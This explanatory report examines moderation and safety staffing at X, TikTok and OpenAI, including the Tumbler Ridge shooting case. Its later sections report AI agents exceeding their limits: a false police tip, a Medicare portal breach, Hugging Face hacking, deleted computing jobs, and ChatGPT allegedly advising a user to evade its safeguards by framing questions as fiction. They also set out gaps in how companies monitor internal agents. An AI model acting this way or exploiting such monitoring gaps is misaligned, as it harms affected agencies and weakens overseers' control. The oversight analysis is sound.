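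They still don't show that the staff cuts caused the increase. X brought back thousands of banned users at about the same time. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives a figure of more than 6,100, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 whom Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. Media reports gave a worldwide figure of 62,000. X did not watch these accounts more closely than others, so hate speech could have increased even if X had kept all its moderators.

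X also changed its rules and how it applied them. It began to label some posts that it would previously have removed and limit their reach, and in July 2023 it said that labeled posts got 81% fewer views. If the number of hateful tweets doubled, exposure to them would therefore less than double. New ownership could also have changed who used the platform and what they felt free to post. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called the combination of fewer safety staff and reinstated accounts "a bit of a perfect storm". Because these changes overlapped, their separate effects can't be measured.

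A comparison between languages would be more informative. If X cut moderators much more in some languages than in others, researchers could check whether hate speech rose more in the languages with deeper cuts. Reinstated accounts and new rules would affect the result only if they also differed between languages in the same way. This comparison would require staffing figures by language from before the takeover, but the earliest public ones date from October 2023.

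### The case for automation

Platforms argue that they need fewer moderators because software now does the routine work faster and more accurately. Global Dating Insights, citing an earlier TikTok report, says software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. This compares well with human moderators, whose error rate Zuckerberg put at more than 10% in 2018. Software can also remove a video before anyone sees it, and it spares moderators from watching the worst material.

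The comparison is slightly unfair to human moderators because they review the cases that are difficult for software. A moderator who spends the day deciding whether a slur is an attack or a joke between friends will make more mistakes than a program that removes copies of known videos. Even a low error rate affects many users. If that rate held for the 98 million uploads that TikTok's software removed in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of those removals were wrong.

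The larger problem is that the 97.6% figure measures only wrongful removals, not how much harmful content the software missed. Facebook's figures show how misleading this can be. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on in early 2020, its software found 88.8% before any user reported it. But leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hate speech in 2021. If Facebook removed 50 of 1,000 hateful posts, and its software found 44 of those 50 before users reported them, it could truthfully report 88% while 950 posts stayed up.

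When the pandemic led Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to send moderators home in March 2020, they relied more on software, and all three warned that it would make more mistakes. Facebook's system, meant to stop profiteering, then flagged posts by volunteers sewing masks for hospitals. Zuckerberg assigned the most sensitive material, including posts about suicide, to full-time employees.

Software has improved a lot since then, and the newest model in the Twitter audit, GPT-5.1, is no longer among the strongest. The model also received only the text of each tweet, without the surrounding conversation or examples of Twitter's past decisions. A current model might do much better. If it could reliably replace two of the three reviewers per tweet, the cost of preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would fall from 7.9% of revenue to about 2.6%, plus the cost of running the model.

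To measure its miss rate, a platform would need a labelled random sample of posts in every major language, like the one Tonneau and colleagues made with 36 annotators. TikTok could produce one with a small fraction of its 3,738 moderators and publish the miss rate alongside its headcount.

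## Monitoring the users of ChatGPT

A member of OpenAI's board testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. Some of them are researchers who do not review users' conversations, and in its public descriptions of its monitoring, OpenAI does not state how many people do. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026.

In the best-documented failure of this monitoring, OpenAI found and banned the account of a teenager who was describing gun violence, but did not tell the police. About eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's decision not to report her depended on its rule for contacting the police. A lack of reviewers does not explain it, since employees had read her conversations and argued about them.

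### From a flag to a ban or a call to the police

Some harmful material takes little judgement to identify. Software can recognise a known image of child abuse by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with a list, a method called hash-matching. A conversation about shooting people is harder to judge, because the user may be planning an attack or writing a novel. Users can also report content. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff aim to review these reports as quickly as possible, but the company sets no deadline.

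When OpenAI finds a violation, it can warn the user, stop them from sharing content, limit their access or close the account. The choice depends partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. After banning someone for violence, the company may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Few cases reach the deeper investigation that can end in a call to the police. At that stage OpenAI assesses the risk against structured criteria and asks mental health and behavioural experts about the difficult cases.

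OpenAI treats suicide differently. ChatGPT directs users who may harm themselves to crisis services, and the company said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that when parents have linked their accounts to their teenager's, the company may alert them if software and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm, without giving them access to the conversation.

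Other staff look for organised misuse, where one flagged account can lead to weeks of work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank, whose website had copied academic work and an index favourable to Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, although the campaign seems to have reached few people. An estimate based on minutes per flag would leave out most of the work in such a case.

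### Two hundred people with different jobs

The figure of 200 comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Verge's live coverage, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, lists the groups that board member Zico Kolter described in court. The last column below is an inference from those descriptions.

| Group | Its work | Does it monitor users? |
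|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Partly, if it builds the detectors |
| Preparedness | The company's framework for catastrophic risks | Mostly research and testing |
| Alignment | Training models to follow human values | No |
| Model policy | The Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave | No |
| Investigations teams | Investigations | Probably |

The last group, and perhaps part of the first, therefore most resembles the reviewers discussed in earlier sections. Kolter's list does not show how many people are in each group or whether the 200 include contractors, who did most of the reviewing at Facebook and X. OpenAI describes its reviewers only as "trained personnel".

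With 200 safety employees for 900 million users, OpenAI would have one per 4.5 million users, compared with one moderator per 167,000 users at Facebook in 2020. But the OpenAI figure includes researchers and may exclude contractors, while the Facebook figure counts only moderators, most of them contractors. The number of people reviewing ChatGPT users could therefore be well below or well above 200. The Pulitzer Center article cited earlier, which described a "tiny group" overwhelmed by disturbing messages, suggests that at least one important team was small.

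Europe's transparency rules have not settled the question of staff size. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does not give a number of moderators, but it explains why the company's counts of enforcement actions are a poor measure of the work involved. OpenAI records two actions when it removes one piece of content and closes the account behind it, and it records some warnings as suspensions.

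### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards against this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays the report and OpenAI's denial.

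The two sides agree on much of what happened. Separate leaders now handle biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that both of them, and a third leader for AI that improves itself, report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) withdrew Engadget's first account and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

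Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the reorganisation probably did not change the headcount. It could still affect monitoring if nobody is clearly responsible for dangers that cross subjects, such as a user who asks for help with both a pathogen and a break-in at a laboratory. But specialists who sit with the people building a model may notice its risks sooner than a central team would.

The company had already broken up a smaller group that year. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the group's seven employees moved to other teams. Their job was to promote OpenAI's mission, so losing the team would not have slowed the review of flagged accounts. But several senior people left the company in 2026, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar. Their departures could affect monitoring more than a reorganisation, since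 someone senior has to decide the hardest cases.

### What other AI companies disclose

Staffing at OpenAI's competitors is just as hard to compare. In August 2025, Anthropic said its Safeguards team included specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, but did not say how many. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. Google's threat researchers have described hackers and propagandists who used its Gemini models, and said Google disabled accounts linked to them. Their reports cover particular groups of attackers and do not include how many people review ordinary users.

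Meta has published large moderation headcounts, including Facebook's 15,000, but these are for social media and do not show who reviews conversations with its AI assistant. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to the same group as X. X's European reports count moderators who work on the social network, so they provide little information about the monitoring of private chats with Grok.

The number of accounts a company bans would not substitute for a missing count of its monitoring staff. Suppose one company bans a million accounts, most of them opened in bulk by spammers, and another bans 10,000 after investigating each one. The second company may have done more work and prevented more harm.

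### More than a million users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

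OpenAI began studying users' emotional well-being fairly late. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) traces the company's first study to a more humanlike voice feature introduced in May 2024. Some testers thanked the chatbot more often when it used the new voice and told it that they would miss it. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users.

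The estimates of distress show why OpenAI relies heavily on ChatGPT's own replies. Spending 15 minutes a week on each user who shows signs of suicidal planning would take about 10,000 full-time reviewers. Most of these users also need help that a reviewer cannot give. ChatGPT can suggest a crisis line immediately, while a reviewer might not see the conversation until the next day.

Humans still need to check some automated replies, because a user may ignore the crisis line and keep asking about methods. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. Clinicians could read a random sample of these conversations to estimate how often that happens. The number of staff needed would depend on the sample size, not on the 1.2 million.

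### Child-safety reports

The best public record of OpenAI's monitoring is its count of reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes reports of child abuse to the police.

| Period | OpenAI's reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

The latest figure, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, works out to about 700 reports a day. This is not the number of abusers found each day. OpenAI explains in its report for 2025 that it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that it files another when it has more information about a very serious case.

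Reports rose 79-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, far more than any plausible rise in abuse. OpenAI gave several reasons, including ChatGPT's growing audience and new features that let people upload images. In late 2024, it had also invested in its capacity to review and act on reports. The count can rise because staff confirm more of the flagged images, even if users upload no more of them, which is the surveillance bias described earlier.

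The later rise, of 69% in a year, more plausibly reflects an increase in material, but ChatGPT's audience also grew a great deal that year, so reports per user must have risen by less than 69% and may not have risen at all. Neither rise shows how much abuse OpenAI missed. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of unflagged uploads.

Better software may bring in still more reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators. Other companies that adopt the tool would also need people to check what it finds.

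Government requests have added to the work. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for information such as account details, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 marked as emergencies, up from the 224, 75 and 10 it reported for the previous six months. Someone has to check each request, and OpenAI refuses some or finds nothing to hand over. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies.

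### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to involve the police.

About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some took the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account without telling anyone outside the company. A spokesperson later said that the user's activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The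 Standard quotes the threshold as "credible or imminent", which would have been easier to meet.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. More than two dozen others were injured.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, it found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. It also gave that account to the police.

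Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI had by then loosened its rule for referring accounts to the police, because a person planning violence might not tell ChatGPT the target, means and time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rule. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence, but she did not commit to a number of staff.

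### Would more reviewers have changed the outcome?

More reviewers would probably not have changed the decision in June 2025. The software had found the account, people had read the conversations, and some had recommended calling the police. A team twice the size would have sent the case to the same managers, who would have applied the same rule. Similarly, in 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found serious problems but had not yet forced the bank to fix them.

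The old rule had a reasonable purpose. OpenAI said that alerting the police more widely could cause unintended harm. Murder is so rare that if the company reported everyone it banned for violent conversations, nearly all of them would be people who were never going to kill anyone. Some would have been writing fiction. Others might have told ChatGPT about violent thoughts because they wanted help, and being reported would discourage them from doing so again.

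But several employees had singled out the Tumbler Ridge account from the other banned accounts as dangerous. A rule that let an experienced reviewer refer a case without knowing the date or target would have produced far fewer false alarms than reporting everyone. OpenAI has since moved towards such a rule. The experts who now help with difficult cases may also be more useful than a larger number of general reviewers.

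Extra staff might have made more difference after the ban. With more investigators, OpenAI could have kept looking for new accounts opened by the people it considered most dangerous, instead of leaving this to software. Investigators could also have checked other platforms. Van Rootselaar is alleged to have simulated a mass shooting in a shopping centre on the gaming platform Roblox. If she had done so by June 2025, and OpenAI could have linked the two accounts, the simulation might have changed the managers' minds.

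The company may have had another chance to refer the account. O'Leary wrote in the letter that the work with outside experts on the new rule took place "several months ago", so the company may have changed the rule before the attack. If it had then rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence under the old rule, it might have referred this one in time. O'Leary does not say whether anyone did this. Rechecking old cases would have taken staff time away from new ones.

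A referral might not have prevented the attack, because the police would have received it about eight months beforehand and would have needed legal grounds to do more than visit. So nobody can say how many lives a better rule would have saved.

### Referrals since the rule changed

A looser rule makes more work for reviewers, who can no longer dismiss a case just for lacking a date or a target. In a post on October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the new rule made.

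The number of referrals is also a poor guide to the number of staff. OpenAI's staff carried out about 400 in-depth investigations in those three months if they referred one in every two cases, but 10,000 if they referred one in 50. It would also help to know what share of the referrals the police took seriously. A high share would suggest that OpenAI was still holding back cases worth reporting, much as U.S. Bank's tests just below its threshold suggested that the bank was.

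According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The most useful additions to that report would be the number of accounts that reviewers examined for possible violence and how long they took to decide.

The company is also trying to handle more cases without reviewers. Under the October plans, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and it may end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence. These measures can work within seconds and at any scale, but they do not warn potential victims, and a person whose chat is ended can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did after her ban.

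### What the lawsuits have revealed

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that teachers and students from the school filed another 30 in September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases because it had left mediation, and the province later sued the company too.

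OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. One reason it gave, quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), was that they involved local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. The company also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

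On December 3 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. She allowed OpenAI to withhold those with advice on weapons and explosives and ordered the release of the rest on December 8. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also describes two Mother Jones articles, based partly on unnamed sources. They allege that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions about mass shootings as fiction.

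On December 7, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the cases, this time arguing that it has no duty to warn the police like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens someone. It also disputes the plaintiffs' account of the conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

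Those numbers support OpenAI's claim that the model often behaved as intended, but they also suggest weaknesses in its monitoring. Software can easily find a user whom ChatGPT has refused hundreds of times, and a reviewer could have looked at the whole pattern instead of one conversation. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI had repeated chances to notice her again before the attack.

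The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent. If the lawsuits go ahead, the plaintiffs could demand internal records showing how many people reviewed violent conversations in 2025, how many cases each handled and who had the authority to call the police.

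## Human review of AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI does not say how many people review ChatGPT conversations, but it and Anthropic have given more precise information about the AI agents they use for their own research and engineering. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. In the summer of 2026, an agent at each company did something it should not have done on a government website. The companies did not contact the affected agencies for almost 12 weeks, and neither company blamed a shortage of staff.

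### How a transcript reaches a person

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a program is slow. The agent opens files, runs tests, edits the code and tests it again. The transcript, or trajectory, records the engineer's instructions, each action the agent takes and the result. It can be far longer than a chat, so a reviewer may need more than the 15 minutes assumed in earlier examples.

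Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. No team of people could review everything those agents do.

Both companies instead use a separate AI model, called a monitor, to read transcripts and flag suspicious activity for human review, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. This monitoring is "offline", meaning the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first harmful step.

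Anthropic monitors some kinds of AI work much more thoroughly than others. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page company document, one monitor checks every response with extended reasoning from the most common types of agent. A second monitor, which also receives the agent's instructions, checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Having more reviewers would not increase the chance that a harmful transcript in that last group reaches the second monitor.

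Another automated stage then removes likely false alarms and summarises the rest. About 50 transcripts a week reach researchers who specialise in keeping AI agents under control. They almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

### Fifty out of 100,000

Pistillo and colleagues took their figures from the companies' own reports. The 50 reviews a week come from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The rate at which monitors flag transcripts, one or two in every thousand, comes from the Anthropic Institute's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*. Apollo cites both documents for the total of 100,000 flags a week. Together, they give:

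share of flags that people review = 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05%

transcripts per week = 100,000 ÷ 0.002 to 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 50 million to 100 million

share of transcripts that people review = 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001% at most

People therefore review one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most one in a million transcripts overall. Reviewing 50 transcripts a week at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours, less than half of one reviewer's productive time. At two hours each, the work would take three or four reviewers. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts at 15 minutes each would take about 830 reviewers.

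Whether 50 reviews a week are too few depends on how many of the 100,000 flags are real problems and how well the filters rank them. If only ten are real and the filters rank them well, 50 reviews could cover them all. If 1% are real, there are 1,000 a week, and 50 reviews would miss at least 95% of them. The count also doesn't show whether researchers review 50 transcripts because only those deserve a person's attention or because they don't have time for more, which was the problem with U.S. Bank's alert caps.

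Pistillo and colleagues estimate that 0.001% to 0.01% of transcripts from OpenAI's coding agents were escalated for review, or one to ten in every 100,000. They inferred this range from *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. The percentages don't give a number of reviewers. If OpenAI's agents produced ten million coding transcripts a week, for example, 100 to 1,000 would be escalated.

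OpenAI's escalation rate is at least ten times Anthropic's, but the difference doesn't measure how careful each company's monitoring is. OpenAI's figure covers only coding, dates from earlier in the year and may use a different definition of a transcript. A monitor that raises more false alarms would also lead to more escalations.

Apollo worries about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. This example is too pessimistic because it assumes people would have to read every flag. Anthropic's filters already handle 20 times as many each week, and Apollo acknowledges that the company could move other employees onto the work in an emergency. A surge would be more dangerous if most of the flags were real, because the filters could not safely discard them.

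### What the counts leave out

People see much more than 0.0001% of agents' work. Apollo's figure counts only dedicated safety reviews, but the engineers who give agents their tasks also look at the results. Anthropic has reported that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that employees are still closely involved in many of them. This doesn't show how carefully employees check the work, and Anthropic has also warned that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

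Other teams also look for problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring by employees during ordinary use, checks on proposed code changes and separate security monitoring. The 50 weekly reviews also don't include special investigations after an incident, which can take far more staff time.

The counts also leave out some agents. Anthropic's flag rate covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors "most" of the settings where it uses its frontier models. In one case described by ai.rud.is, an unmonitored Anthropic agent deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, and employees found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. More reviewers would not have helped, because there was no record for them to read. Anthropic's *Improving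 our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

### A false tip and a breached portal

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form to say it might have information about a case. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the site's records and never went to detectives.

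Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). If it discovered the tip after September 18, it spent at most 19 days working out what had happened and reporting it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that the company had not informed them for months, but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time.

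In the more serious Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10.

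| | False tip in Philadelphia | Medicare portal in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | July 18 | June 19 |
| Time for the company to detect it | more than two months | up to 54 days |
| Time to understand and report it | at most about 19 days | at least 29 days |
| Total before the agency was told | 81 days | 83 days |
| Explanation from the company | the model's behaviour | for late reporting, an unfinished investigation |

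In both cases, detection took longer than anything that followed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of old agent runs. It had started that review after a July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More reviewers could have saved most of the 54 days if a monitor had flagged the Medicare run in June and nobody had read the flag, but they would have made no difference if no monitor had flagged it. Information Age's timeline has no entry between the breach and August 12 that shows whether a monitor flagged the run.

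The delay between detection and reporting was partly OpenAI's choice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) cites the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A bigger team might have finished the investigation earlier, but the company could have sent a short warning in August with the staff it had. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

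The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia's security team checked once a day. Nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The team confirmed the weakness on September 15, after a weekend, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Someone watching the inbox around the clock would have saved about a day and a half, a small part of the total delay.

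Anthropic also gave an explanation unrelated to staffing. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company contacted the Philadelphia police, covers several kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic attributed most of them to Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task, and said it was changing the model's training.

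Detection can be much faster when a monitor checks for the right thing. Pistillo and colleagues describe another OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to stop the agent. More reviewers could hardly have shortened the three-minute wait, but someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the run sooner might have shortened the two and a half hours.

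Understanding an incident can take a lot of work even after people know where to look. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined how agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They also used about $400,000 worth of AI processing.

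### Who checks the monitors?

The companies' best argument for automated monitoring is that it covers far more than people could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At 15 minutes per transcript, about 1,600 people would have needed a year to read them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

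But an automated search can also miss things without anyone noticing. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set that this search had overlooked, which employees came across in August while gathering material for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it, so missing an incident also delays the report.

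Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal a model misbehaving on a large scale. Mowshowitz replies that the company did not notice real break-ins during its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The objection is strong, but those break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests, where Anthropic expected Claude to attack simulated systems and did not realise that some of the targets were real.

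A monitor can stop working for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests were off for outside contractors who rated its models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. The same setting stopped the system from recording flags, so reviewers had no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no worrying misuse. Someone regularly sending test requests through the system would probably have found the fault much earlier.

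Both companies test their monitors on invented transcripts of an agent misbehaving. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that the published results reveal little about the whole process. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is reassuring only if the employees had found more than the obvious cases.

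The human reviewers have been tested even less. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo wants companies to plant known faults and disclose how many get past both monitors and people. Reviewers may rely too heavily on an AI model's output. In an Anthropic experiment that Apollo cites, people made the choice their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour in 86% of cases. They were making research decisions rather than reviewing flags, but Anthropic's reviewers also depend on AI to select and summarise what they read.

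Some checks also need a named person to be responsible for them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from the cybersecurity tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed whether anyone noticed unusual traffic.

Checking monitors takes far fewer people than doing their work by hand. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic could also have people read a random sample of the flags its filters discard, much like a bank's below-threshold test. Reading 200 a week at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, which is less than two full-time reviewers' work. If none of the 200 were real problems, Anthropic could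 be about 95% confident that the true share was below 1.5%, or up to 1,500 missed problems a week. After a year of samples with no real problems, that limit would fall to about 30 a week.

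## What laws and proposals ask of AI companies

None of the main AI safety laws in Europe or the United States sets a minimum number of monitoring staff. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" resources, while laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's strictest rules for search engines will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, but only platforms, not search engines, must publish their number of moderators. Some researchers want companies to disclose how much their monitoring misses instead.

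| Rule | Kind of duty | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report incidents | "without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, Measure 8.2 | Have enough resources | "appropriate for the systemic risks" |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Have enough resources for compliance | "sufficient authority, stature and resources" |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 42(2) | Publish moderator numbers (platforms only) | "human resources" |
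| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | "within 15 days" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | "within seventy-two hours" |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit | "detailed assessment" of "internal controls" |

### "Appropriate" resources in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: testing the models, assessing and reducing "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons), tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. A separate duty to monitor products after release will cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general chatbots.

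Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet the four duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closer to a staffing rule than any of the American laws. Measure 8.2 makes a company's management responsible for overseeing resources that are "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". It lists human resources first, then money, information and computing power. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. The staff must therefore be able to do that work, but the measure sets no ratio of staff to users.

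The code's wording on monitoring after release is just as general. Companies that sign it must carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring", for example by collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find faults, or analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. They must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their models.

The code is more specific about who is responsible. A company can meet the measure on responsibilities partly by putting at least one senior executive in charge of supporting and monitoring its risk management. That executive must not also run research or product development. Europe's rule for drug companies is similar in that it requires a qualified person with real authority but does not set the size of the team.

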